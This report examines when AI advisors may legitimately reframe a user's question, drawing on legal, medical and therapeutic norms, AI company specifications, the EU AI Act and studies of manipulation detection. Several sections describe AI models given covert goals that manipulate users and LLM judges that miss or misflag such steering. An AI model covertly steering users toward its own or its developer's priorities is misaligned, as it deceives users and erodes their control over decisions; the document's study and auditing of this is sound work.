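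This position is persuasive for a single reply that the principal can check. If the manager has both scanners' prices, scan counts, power bills and repair records, the advisor's motive hardly matters. The position is weaker when the principal depends on the advisor to decide what is worth mentioning. The manager who bought ten greener machines could have checked everything the advisor said about electricity, but had no way to check what the advisor left out about repairs.

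So to be informed, the principal must hear only true things and also know how the advisor chose which true things to say. The advisor's motive is useful evidence of that, because a principal who knows that the advisor campaigns for energy saving can tell roughly what the advisor is likely to leave out. The motive matters much less if the advisor reliably mentions the strongest points on both sides, but the principal may have no way to tell whether the advisor does this without knowing the motive.

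### Combining the tests

One way to combine the tests is to require a reframing to pass all four. This rule is easy to state and hard to game, since an advisor can't make up for dodging the question by being especially polite. It suits advisors who sell something, because a salesperson rarely has a good reason to leave a question unanswered. But it needs an exception for emergencies, or the pharmacist's reframing would fail.

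Another way is to weight the tests by what is at stake. The danger to the patient's life then outweighs the missing comparison of antacids. Philosophers who think manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, reason similarly. Others think manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all. The difference affects what the advisor still owes the principal. A patient having a heart attack no longer needs to know about antacids, so the pharmacist owes nothing more. An executive whose advisor raised an urgent problem just before a meeting still needs an answer about the budget, and the advisor should give it as soon as possible.

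The weakness of weighting is that the advisor usually judges the stakes. The energy enthusiast may sincerely believe that the planet is at stake in every purchase, and so feel entitled to always skip the cost comparison. And for some choices, such as those about the end of life, high stakes are a reason for the advisor to press less.

Another option is to treat the tests only as warning signs, which fits Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has typical features but no strict definition. A failed test would be a reason to ask whose priorities explain the reframing. The pharmacist has a quick and convincing answer, and the advisor who said "the real question" may not. Someone reviewing many replies can also add up signs that would mean little individually, such as a run of remarks that all favour energy. But warning signs give an advisor little guidance about what to write,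 and a company could explain away each one.

An advisor is therefore better off trying to pass all four tests, with a narrow exception for urgent danger when someone else can review the reply afterwards. A reviewer is better off treating a failed test as a warning sign and asking the counterfactual question about that reply. The reviewer should also ask it about a sample of replies that passed every test, because the one-sided advisor's replies would all pass.

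## What do existing rules for advisors require?

Lawyers, doctors, therapists and financial advisers sometimes have reason to change a client's question, and each profession has rules or customs for doing so. AI companies have begun writing similar standards for their models, and the European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI. Most of these texts contain a version of two or more of the four tests, though none was written with the tests in mind.

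### Lawyers can widen the question, but the client sets the goal

American lawyers work under state rules that are mostly based on the Model Rules. Rule 1.2(a), which appears in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and to consult the client about the means. Suppose a client wants to settle cheaply with a former business partner and stay on good terms. If the lawyer thinks she could win far more in court, she can tell the client so, but she can't run the case as if the client's goal were to get the most money.

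Rule 2.1 allows a lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations that may be relevant to the client's situation, as well as the law. According to the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, purely technical advice can be inadequate. A lawyer may take a request for such advice at face value if the client has legal experience, but may have to tell a client without it that more is involved than the law.

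The same distinction would help the scanner advisor. A manager who has bought twenty scanners and says "we only care about cost" has probably thought about running costs and patient numbers, while someone buying their first may not know what they are ruling out. But the advisor decides who counts as inexperienced, and an advisor with a cause may put almost every client in that group.

Lawyers normally wait for a client to ask before giving advice. Under the Minnesota comments, a lawyer may have to speak up if the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences, and can volunteer advice whenever that appears to be in the client's interest. The comments don't list the public's interest as a separate reason to volunteer advice, though a lawyer can still discuss how a plan would affect other people.

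Rule 1.4 comes closest to the answer test. Minnesota's version, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, requires lawyers to comply promptly with reasonable requests for information and to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. If a client expects help that the rules forbid, the lawyer must say so. A lawyer who fundamentally disagrees with what the client wants to do can withdraw under Rule 1.16. So a lawyer with a cause can argue for it or withdraw, but can't quietly pursue it while still representing the client.

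### Doctors and the patient's values

A doctor's freedom to reframe depends partly on whether the patient already knows what they want. In a 1992 paper, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship, each with a different view of the patient's values. The Council of Europe's *IV. Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* calls the paper influential. For example, a patient with a bad knee might ask which treatment would get them back to work soonest.

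An informative doctor assumes the patient's values are settled and compares the recovery times. An interpretive doctor thinks the patient's values may be unclear or conflicting, and helps the patient work out whether a quick return matters more than avoiding another operation later. A deliberative doctor treats the values themselves as open to discussion, and might argue that the patient should care more about being able to walk at seventy. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and presents the information in a way that encourages the patient to agree.

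The paternalistic doctor comes closest to covert substitution. The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, in which a doctor may try to change what a patient cares about, but should discuss only values connected with the patient's health and should persuade without coercing. The scanner advisor could adopt a similar limit on which values to discuss. A purchasing consultant has some standing to argue that hospitals undervalue reliability, but much less to argue about a hospital's climate obligations.

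Patients may still find a doctor's persuasion hard to resist, since they are often frightened and the doctor knows more. The interpretive model carries less of this risk. An advisor who asks the manager, "Has your board made any commitments that should affect this?" gives them a chance to remember the energy promise without telling them how much to care about it.

### Therapists who steer on purpose

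Even an advisor who mostly asks questions can steer a client. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method developed by William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, helps people who are unsure about changing a habit such as heavy drinking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and dwells on them. If a client says, "Drinking helps me relax, but my wife is worried", the counsellor is likely to ask about the wife's worry.

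The counsellor chooses which of the client's reasons get attention, and the client may not notice. It is hard to call this deception, because the client supplies every reason. The scanner advisor could favor some reasons in the same way, by asking a follow-up question whenever the manager mentions electricity and moving on whenever the manager mentions cost.

Miller discussed the ethics of this in a 1994 paper. Defenders of the method say that it can't create a motive the client doesn't have, and that most clients came for help with the habit. The first argument is weaker, because undecided clients have motives on both sides and strengthening one of them can still decide the matter. Miller and Rollnick have advised counsellors not to use the method when they have a personal stake in the client's choice that may conflict with the client's interests.

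For some decisions, they recommend deliberate neutrality, which they call equipoise. A counsellor talking to someone about whether to donate a kidney or have a child should decide in advance not to favour either answer, and then explore both sides evenly. This takes effort, because a counsellor can steer the conversation just by sounding more interested in one side. In 2015, Miller and Gary Rose argued from a review of the evidence that going evenly through the pros and cons tends to weaken an undecided person's commitment to change. That is acceptable when the counsellor should not prefer an answer, but unhelpful for a drinker who has asked for help to stop.

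### Consenting to a conflict of interest

Lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to put the client's interests ahead of their own. According to the preamble to the Model Rules, reprinted in ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), nearly all hard ethical problems in law come from conflicts among a lawyer's duties to clients, duties to the legal system, and interest in "remaining an ethical person while earning a satisfactory living".

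When a lawyer's own interest could seriously limit their work for a client, Rule 1.7 generally requires the client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. The law firm Hinshaw (2021) connects this requirement with the duty to explain matters to clients. Consent is informed only if the lawyer has explained the material risks and reasonable alternatives. The lawyer must also reasonably believe they can still represent the client competently and diligently, so some conflicts are too serious for consent to resolve.

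The US Securities and Exchange Commission took a similar position on investment advisers in 2019. An adviser has to eliminate a conflict or disclose it specifically enough for the client to give informed consent. Telling clients that a conflict "may" exist isn't adequate if it already does. For the scanner advisor, "we may receive payments from manufacturers" would be too vague, and "B's maker pays me if you buy it" would be much better.

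This is stricter than the explicitness test, because the client must both hear the disclosure and agree. It also keeps a minimum standard in place after the client agrees, which matters because people often follow advice even when they know about the advisor's conflict. The rules are less useful against a sincere enthusiast, who may see no conflict to disclose.

### What AI companies ask of their models

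Anthropic's constitution, a document the company uses to shape Claude's behaviour, includes a version of the publicity principle that Claude applies to itself. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic tells Claude that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test would catch an advisor who says "the real question" because the phrase stops clients arguing, but not one who is comfortable with their own leaning or doesn't know they have one.

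Anthropic also wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a synonym may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal and would, in a small way, replace the question they asked.

Other parts of the constitution cover the remaining tests. Claude should point out when a plan looks mistaken but respect the person's decision. It should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. And it should encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

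OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is more explicit about priorities. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as steering. The one-sided advisor, who gave true information but only when it favoured saving energy, would break this rule. When a request is unclear, the assistant can state its assumptions and answer, which lets the user correct them. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and, once the user has understood, respect their choice.

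Both documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may behave differently. "No agenda of its own" is also hard to apply to a model whose priorities came from its developer. If OpenAI trained a model to mention energy to every hospital, the agenda would be OpenAI's, but the manager would have the same complaint.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

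The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the rule just by showing that it didn't want the result. The word "purposefully" makes this less clear. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques that its provider never intended. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what the article means.

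The Commission also explains that a system may lawfully try to persuade people, including by appealing to their emotions, if it is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and leaves them free to choose. These conditions resemble the explicitness and decline tests.

Most covert substitution would probably fall below the ban's threshold for harm. A hospital that spends €0.9 million on scanner B gets 40,500 scans over five years, while the same money at scanner A's rate would buy 45,000. Patients would be worse off without those 4,500 scans, but a court might not consider the loss significant harm caused by an AI system. An advisor could therefore comfortably comply with the ban while giving poor advice.

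| Rules | Explicitness | Answer | Decline | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Explain enough for an informed decision | Comply with reasonable requests for information | Client sets the objectives | Not directly |
| Deliberative doctors | Argue openly for health values | Give the medical facts | Persuade without coercing | Patient may revise their values |
| Neutral therapists | No specific rule | Explore both sides | Favour neither choice | Not directly |
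| Investment advisers | Disclose conflicts specifically | Fit advice to the client's objectives | Client can refuse consent | Not directly |
| Anthropic | Use only influence Claude could disclose | Say what Claude can't help with | Respect the person's decision | Encourage only reliance they would endorse |
| OpenAI | State assumptions, have no agenda | Address the request | Respect the choice after raising a concern | Consider long-term goals |
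| EU Article 5 | No deceptive techniques | None | No serious impairment of choice | Would they have decided otherwise? |

### Forethought's draft instructions

In April 2026, Forethought, a research organisation, drafted text that an AI company could add to a document like the constitution or the Model Spec. The draft deals with reframing more directly than either document does. Forethought spent a couple of days on it and calls its conclusions very tentative.

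In the draft, the AI is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should ask questions when it lacks context, but give a recommendation if someone wants one and it knows enough. It can suggest options the user has missed, point out biases that anyone in the user's position might have, and ask whether to take more time, gather more information or involve more people in a big decision.

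Forethought also limits when an AI should reframe a question. It says the AI should answer a clear question if it can, and shouldn't offer a reframing that the user would find frustrating. The more important the decision and the narrower the user's approach, the stronger the case for reframing. In each case, the AI should ask whether the user would thank it for the reframing, "either now or in hindsight".

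The instruction "don't frustrate them" can conflict with the question "would they thank you in hindsight?" because a user may be annoyed by a warning today and grateful for it next year. That gratitude may also come from values the AI has encouraged.

The next part covers considerations the user didn't ask about, including harms and benefits to other people. The AI may raise them if they are important, but it shouldn't pretend that they bear directly on the question when they don't. Forethought suggests the phrase "One thing that I'll flag separately". The AI should be more willing to speak up when a person of integrity would feel obliged to, and should hold back if the user is likely to find the point preachy or irrelevant.

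Finally, the AI should disagree openly and briefly, giving its view and a reason before moving on. It should still help with a decision it disagrees with, unless helping would break its rules against causing harm. These instructions cover all four tests. Explicitness about interest is the least developed, since the AI has to admit that a point is separate but doesn't always have to say where its concern for the point comes from.

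### A senator's priorities

Forethought illustrates the draft with the example of an aide to a US senator who sits on the committee that handles health legislation. The aide uploads a briefing on about a dozen bills and asks for help with a memo recommending two or three to prioritise. The senator wants to get things passed and to take positions that are popular in her state, where her seat isn't very safe.

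In Forethought's model reply, the AI begins with bills that do well on those criteria, including one with bipartisan support and another that suits the state. It then separately flags a pandemic preparedness bill, saying the bill probably isn't the easiest to pass or the most popular but could matter enormously in another pandemic. The AI adds that it doesn't know whether this changes anything for the senator, then returns to "the main question" and offers more detail on any of the bills.

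The AI could easily have promoted the pandemic bill covertly, by putting it in the top three and claiming that voters who remember COVID would reward the senator for it. The aide might have copied that into the memo, and the senator would have chosen the bill for a political advantage it didn't have. In Forethought's version, the AI avoids this by admitting that the bill does badly on the senator's criteria.

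The reply does well on the answer test because the aide gets useful candidates before hearing about anything else. The aide can also ignore the pandemic bill without any effort, because the AI returns to the original question without waiting for the aide to say no. In the compute-allocation dialogue, however, the executive has to use a turn to get back to the original question.

The wording is less neutral than the structure. The AI remarks on how little has happened since COVID "despite the obvious lessons", but gives no reason why someone might oppose the bill. Someone who supports pandemic preparedness might still think the bill costs too much, duplicates existing programmes or is badly written.

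It is also unclear why the AI picked out this bill. Another of the dozen might reduce deaths in childbirth or make insulin cheaper, and those would benefit the public too. If the AI really wants to raise public benefit, it could offer to rank all the bills by that measure:

> "I've ranked these by how likely they are to pass and how popular they'd be in your state. I can also rank all twelve by how much good I think they'd do. On that measure, I'd put the pandemic bill first, though I'm unsure how well it would work."

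The aide can then see that the AI is using a criterion of its own and check whether it has applied that criterion evenly. The senator should get the same explanation because she makes the decision. She may read only the memo, so it must still separate her criteria from the AI's after the aide edits it.

Forethought also compared its preferred replies with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Replies from a couple of the models mentioned the pandemic bill's impact, but only in passing, and Forethought wanted it raised more directly. Someone who worries about AI steering users might prefer the passing mention.

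### Should an AI bring up benefits to society?

The case for doing so rests on how many decisions AI will influence. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI systems to advise political leaders and company heads and to draft laws. They argue that even a modest effect on each conversation could add up to an enormous one across hundreds of millions of conversations. People also often ask for help without a fully formed goal. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak views about the candidates, or even about how to choose between them, and so be content with many kinds of answer.

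MacAskill and Davidson think that some changes to an AI's behaviour could benefit society with little inconvenience to users. For example, a person might find an AI's encouragement to reflect on their values slightly annoying, but not enough to switch to another AI. They acknowledge that competition and users' instructions limit companies' freedom over how their AIs behave, but argue that these limits are loose, since today's leading models already differ and still succeed.

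The same facts worry people on the other side. Suppose 200 congressional offices ask the same AI about the same dozen bills, and its remark about the pandemic bill persuades one office in twenty to prioritise that bill. Ten offices have changed their plans because of a choice one company made when training the AI, even though each aide heard an honest, clearly separate remark and was free to ignore it. If the company had cared more about childbirth, the ten offices might have taken up a different bill. Voters who dislike the developer's priorities can't vote it out as they could a senator.

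The fact that users wouldn't switch is also weak reassurance, because a person may put up with a mild annoyance without agreeing to its purpose. MacAskill and Davidson warn of a political version of this danger, in which an AI that encodes one company's values, or seems to, provokes a backlash and governments treat the company as a threat.

But saying nothing also has effects at scale. If the AI helps 200 offices find bills that pass easily and please voters, and never mentions anything else, it makes all of them better at pursuing those goals. A good human adviser to a senator would sometimes say, "This one won't win you any votes, but it could save a lot of lives." It would be odd to hold AI advisers to a lower moral standard. However, a human adviser speaks to one senator, and other senators have advisers with different moral concerns, whereas a single AI would raise the same cause with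 everyone.

So the objection applies most strongly to a company that privately picks the causes, and less to an AI that mentions any serious effects on other people and says when it is going beyond the user's criteria. The company could also publish the considerations it has trained the AI to raise. MacAskill and Davidson favour working out some rules for AI behaviour in advance with a broad coalition, and one of their scenarios features rules developed with input from both major US parties. Such rules would be less likely to reflect only one company's priorities, but a coalition can also leave people out.

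### An advisor with only the user's values

A more radical answer is to build advisors that have no cause of their own to promote. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, proposes personalised AI advisors that help people live better by their own standards. The advisor would learn about a person from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps data about their behaviour. It would then build one model of the person as they are and another of the person they want to be, and give advice meant to narrow the gap between the two.

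In Lang's example, a guest asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If the guest wants to be a strict vegetarian, the advisor will remind them of that goal. If not, the advisor has no reason to bring up animal welfare. Similarly, an advisor personalised to the hospital manager would bring up energy only if the manager cared about it or thought a good manager would.

The difficulty comes when the guest replies that they no longer want to be a vegetarian. The advisor may have misunderstood them from the start, their values may have changed, or they may be making excuses because dinner smells good. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that always holds people to their old values will ignore real changes of mind, but always accepting their latest statement would indulge every lapse.

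Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user each give reasons. The advisor might ask what has changed, or whether the guest has kept other commitments despite finding them hard. The more abrupt and less explained the change, the more explanation the advisor expects before updating its picture of the user. Lang stresses that the advisor can't veto the user's decision.

This is hard to reconcile with the decline test. A manager who says "we don't care about energy any more" shouldn't have to persuade the advisor that this is true. In Yang's experiments, assistants that relied on an earlier understanding of the user sometimes withheld or changed what the user had asked for. A personalised advisor would need to carry out a clear instruction even if it doubts that the instruction reflects the person's deeper values.

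Lang also discusses what he calls the interference problem, in which people may trust a machine's description of their values too much and then change to fit it. He suggests that advisors default to language that biases users as little as possible, and let users choose a more forceful style.

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the proposal neglects power. Whoever builds the advisor could use it to manipulate people, and the advisor has an advantage in any dispute about what someone values. For example, it could tell a user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and few people could produce a comparable record. Queloz wants protection against domination to take priority over help with personal goals, and the public to be able to contest the norms that govern such advisors.

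*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang 2025) replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told you the same thing about yourself, you would be right to take it seriously. But those people can correct each other, whereas one advisor has selected all 132 occasions. The comparison works better if the user can search the record for occasions the advisor left out.

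Lang accepts that it would be hard to verify that a "personalised" advisor isn't covertly promoting someone else's values. He also accepts that the advisor needs some built-in commitments, including a theory of how people's values change. His design borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard, and he suggests that a company could disclose this by advertising the advisor as "Callardian".

Under this proposal, the senator's aide would hear about the pandemic bill only if the aide or the senator wanted to be the kind of person who supports it. That protects them from the developer's causes but does nothing for people who would die in a pandemic. Lang considers a similar worry about users with repugnant values. He replies that close self-examination may make bad values less likely to last, and accepts that developers could exclude extreme ones. But a senator who simply wants to be re-elected has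 no extreme values to exclude, and may still want the same thing after any amount of self-examination.

### Do people want recommendations from AI?

Professional rules assume that clients want an advisor's opinion, but clients may not want one from an AI. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public how they would like to receive advice about health and finance. The study compared four designs, based on philosophical debates about whether an advisor should aim for good outcomes or protect people's control over their decisions. People consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred information alone from an AI, but information with a recommendation from a human expert.

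The second preference fits other evidence. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments in which people judged human advisers less competent and less helpful when the advisers left the decision entirely to them. People seem to think a human expert who refuses to recommend anything has failed to do the job, while many would rather an AI not make a recommendation.

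This is a modest reason for AI advisors to give information first and wait for someone to ask for a recommendation. It is only modest because people's stated preferences may not match what they do. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes the paper's point that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them. The preference may also depend on how the AI is presented. Wiesenfeld and Nov cite research which found that people follow an AI's advice almost as readily as a human's when the AI seems more human.

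In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people were more willing to use an AI for advice on a task than to let it act for them. When they chose advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisors that had recommended decisions in line with their own values. That suggests a market for something like Lang's personalised advisors, though people might also choose them because they like being agreed with.

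A preference for information over recommendations doesn't settle the dispute about the pandemic bill. Forethought's example reply never recommends the bill, so an aide who wanted only information couldn't object to its form. But the AI chose that bill from a dozen for an extra paragraph and gave no information about the good the others might do.

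## Which of the tests can be checked in practice?

An auditor can apply the explicitness and answer tests using the transcript of one conversation. The other two tests need more evidence, and working out whose priorities the advisor serves requires comparing many replies.

| To check | The auditor needs | The auditor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | One transcript, and ideally the advisor's instructions | Whether the advisor announced the change and gave a reason | Whether that was the real reason |
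| Answer | One transcript and the figures behind it | Whether the reply answers the question, and correctly | Relevant facts that neither side mentioned |
| Decline | At least one more turn, after the principal says no | Whether the advisor drops the subject and keeps helping | Whether a less confident principal would have said no |
| Endorsement | The principal, later and informed | Whether they approve | How far the advice produced the approval |
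| Whose priorities | Many replies to nearly identical prompts | Which facts make the reframing appear or disappear | Leanings that affect every version equally |

### Reading a single conversation

A transcript is more useful to an auditor who already knows the correct answer. For example, if an advisor quietly added environmental damage to the prices, only an auditor who had worked out scans per euro from the manager's own figures would catch it. The company's instructions also help, because they may contradict the advisor's stated reason.

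Few auditors can read thousands of transcripts, so researchers often use a language model, called a judge, to do it. The political interview competition suggests that software can distinguish answers from evasions reasonably well. Detecting manipulation in general is harder and may not be the right goal.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind evaluation with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, and others read one-sided cards. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to promote one side using manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a covert goal but no instruction to use such tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

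A judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. Yet the model changed people's minds about policy nearly as well without the instruction. Compared with people who read the cards, people who talked to the model had 2.1 times the odds of switching sides when it had the instruction and 1.8 times the odds when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. An auditor who only counted tactics might therefore wrongly conclude that the covert goal alone was fairly harmless.

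None of the eight tactics involves changing the question. "The real question is which scanner is sustainable" contains no threat or deadline, so this judge probably wouldn't flag it. The evaluation is a good test of whether a model will use scare tactics, but it doesn't test reframing.

The judge was also less reliable on borderline cases. It was right on 94.8 percent of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57.3 percent of replies that an earlier version had flagged. The human labels aren't a reliable standard either. When experts reviewed a small number of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more than chance. Their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured something more stable than lay opinion, but 0.15 is very weak support for that.

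*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a reframing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 500 user messages for each of six kinds of behaviour, tested 20 models on them (most of them since replaced by newer ones), and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. In the "Avoid Value Manipulation" part, the user has a strange criterion, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, and following it means giving up something conventional, such as money. A model does well if it works with the user's criterion and badly if it steers the user back towards the conventional choice. This is like the scanner case, except that the user has the unusual priority and the advisor has the conventional one.

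The average score was 41.6 percent. Meta's models averaged 56.2 percent and Anthropic's 23.3 percent, although Anthropic's did best on the benchmark overall. The judge starts each reply at ten points and deducts some for each fault, so these scores are not rates of manipulation. When Sturgeon and colleagues read samples themselves, they thought the models generally accepted the users' odd values.

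The score also doesn't show whether a model that brought up money did so openly, or whether it still answered the question. An auditor could keep the prompts but have the judge check whether the reply identifies the best option by the user's own criterion, and whether it labels any other criterion as an addition.

Other parts of the benchmark can conflict with the answer test. "Defer Important Decisions" penalises a model for making a major life decision when the user asks it to, so "I'd take the job" would presumably lose points for answering the question. "Ask Clarifying Questions" rewards a model for asking about missing information, but models scored only 12.8 percent on average. The best model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9 percent, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. An auditor should therefore test an advisor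 with the instructions it is given in real use.

To check the judge, o3, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between each person and the average of the others. Four language models used as judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.72 to 0.80. This doesn't prove that models are better judges than people, because models trained on similar text may agree while missing the same substitutions.

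### Saying no and reading the next reply

HumanAgencyBench stops after one reply, so it can't apply the decline test. To do that, the auditor has to write back, for example with "We only care about cost", and see whether the advisor drops the subject.

It is harder to tell whether the advisor still tries as hard to help after the manager declines its reframing. The auditor could compare that conversation with one in which the manager says from the start that only cost matters, so there is nothing to decline. In both, the manager then asks what to check before signing. If the manager usually gets two vague suggestions after declining but six useful ones in the other conversation, the advisor is penalising refusal.

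Who is refusing also matters. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) outlines a benchmark that scores whether advice leaves the decision with the user, offers alternatives and treats the user as competent. Models tended to push people in less powerful roles towards compromise and to support people in more powerful roles in holding their position. The outline gives no figures, but an auditor could easily test for this by having a junior nurse and the hospital's director decline the same suggestion.

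Auditors often use a language model to play the principal, and it may not decline the way a person would. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,927 messages from 238 people talking to a manipulative advisor. An on-screen warning system was active from the advisor's third reply, but people still went along without resistance in 40.5 percent of the messages. Only 6.6 percent contained an explicit refusal, even counting ones as mild as "I'm good with the paper", and fewer than 5 percent challenged the advisor's motives.

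A simulated manager who writes "Please restrict your analysis to cost" gives the advisor a much clearer signal than many real people would. The auditor can make the test more realistic by having the simulated manager decline the way real people do, including half-heartedly.

The advisor may also behave differently with a simulated principal. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it wasn't. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently. But they point out that researchers can prompt a model more aggressively when no real person will read its replies, so this difference may not explain the whole increase.

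### Asking the principal afterwards

The experiment by Smith and colleagues comes closest to the endorsement test. In it, 488 people in the United States asked an AI advisor about a topic they were unsure of, such as managing their money. The advisor ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering the person towards risky investments.

About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. After the advisor's third reply, it displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained what hidden aim it might serve. People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the advisor's aim on a 100-point scale of belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points. The effect was much clearer than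 that of the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, perhaps because DISARM explained how particular sentences were influencing the reader.

The researchers then told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had used DISARM still rated it lower than the others did. The timing of a disclosure therefore seems to affect how people judge advice. If an auditor explains everything only at the end, the principal may judge the advice more favorably than if they had known all along.

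People rated whether the advice was accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful, and whether they planned to act on it. To apply the endorsement test, an auditor would also have to ask, "Knowing this, are you glad the advisor raised the subject?" The auditor would do better to ask again a few weeks later, since these ratings came minutes after the conversation.

Without that information, the principal's opinion is weak evidence. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment conversations, the average answer was 3.8 out of 5, even though the model had a covert goal in all of them. Confidence is no better as evidence, because people in the DISARM experiment became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs whether or not they saw the warnings.

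Software that could predict from a transcript how far an advisor had moved someone's beliefs would save auditors a lot of work. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing manipulation detectors could do this. They used PUPPET, a collection of conversations between 1,035 people and AI advisors, many of which had hidden aims. The detectors' scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The best of them, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

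Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's belief after the conversation. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points. The standard deviation of the actual changes was about 22, so assuming the same average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

Good advice changes people's minds too, so even a perfect prediction of belief change would not show whether a reframing was legitimate. Some of the hidden aims in PUPPET were meant to benefit the user.

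### When most of the alarms are false

Suppose an auditor has 400 conversations, and 8 of them (2 percent) contain a covert substitution. The auditor uses a judge that catches 80 percent of the substitutions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other conversations. The judge will catch about 6 of the 8 substitutions and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 392 conversations, so only about 6 of its 26 flags will be correct.

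The share of correct flags is the rate of correct flags divided by the rate of all flags:

(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25 percent.

If 20 percent of the conversations contained a substitution, 80 percent of the same judge's flags would be right. We therefore need to know how common substitutions are, as well as the judge's error rates, to tell how far to trust a flag.

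In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured the error rates of real judges. They had models write replies with ten kinds of hidden agenda, including commercial promotion and emotional manipulation, along with clean replies for comparison. The table applies some of their results to the 400 conversations. It assumes that the judges would detect covert substitution equally well, which nobody has tested.

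| Judge | Problems caught | Clean replies wrongly flagged | Flags in 400 conversations | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, knowing which agenda to look for | 82% | 11% | 50 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, not knowing | 73% | 10% | 45 | 6 |
| o3, not knowing | 48% | 3% | 16 | 4 |

A cautious judge such as o3 produces fewer false alarms but misses half the problems. Real conversations would probably be harder for every judge, since Srivastav and colleagues made the agendas obvious and kept each exchange to one turn. When they gave GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once, it wrongly flagged 21 percent of the clean replies, so it seems better to ask a judge one narrow question at a time.

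False alarms do little harm if a person checks every flag, and reading 26 conversations might take a morning. They do much more harm if a company uses the flags to warn users automatically, or if someone reports 26 flags as 26 cases of manipulation. They also make it hard to estimate how common the problem is, because this judge would flag about 20 of 400 conversations with a perfectly honest advisor, and could easily flag 26 by chance.

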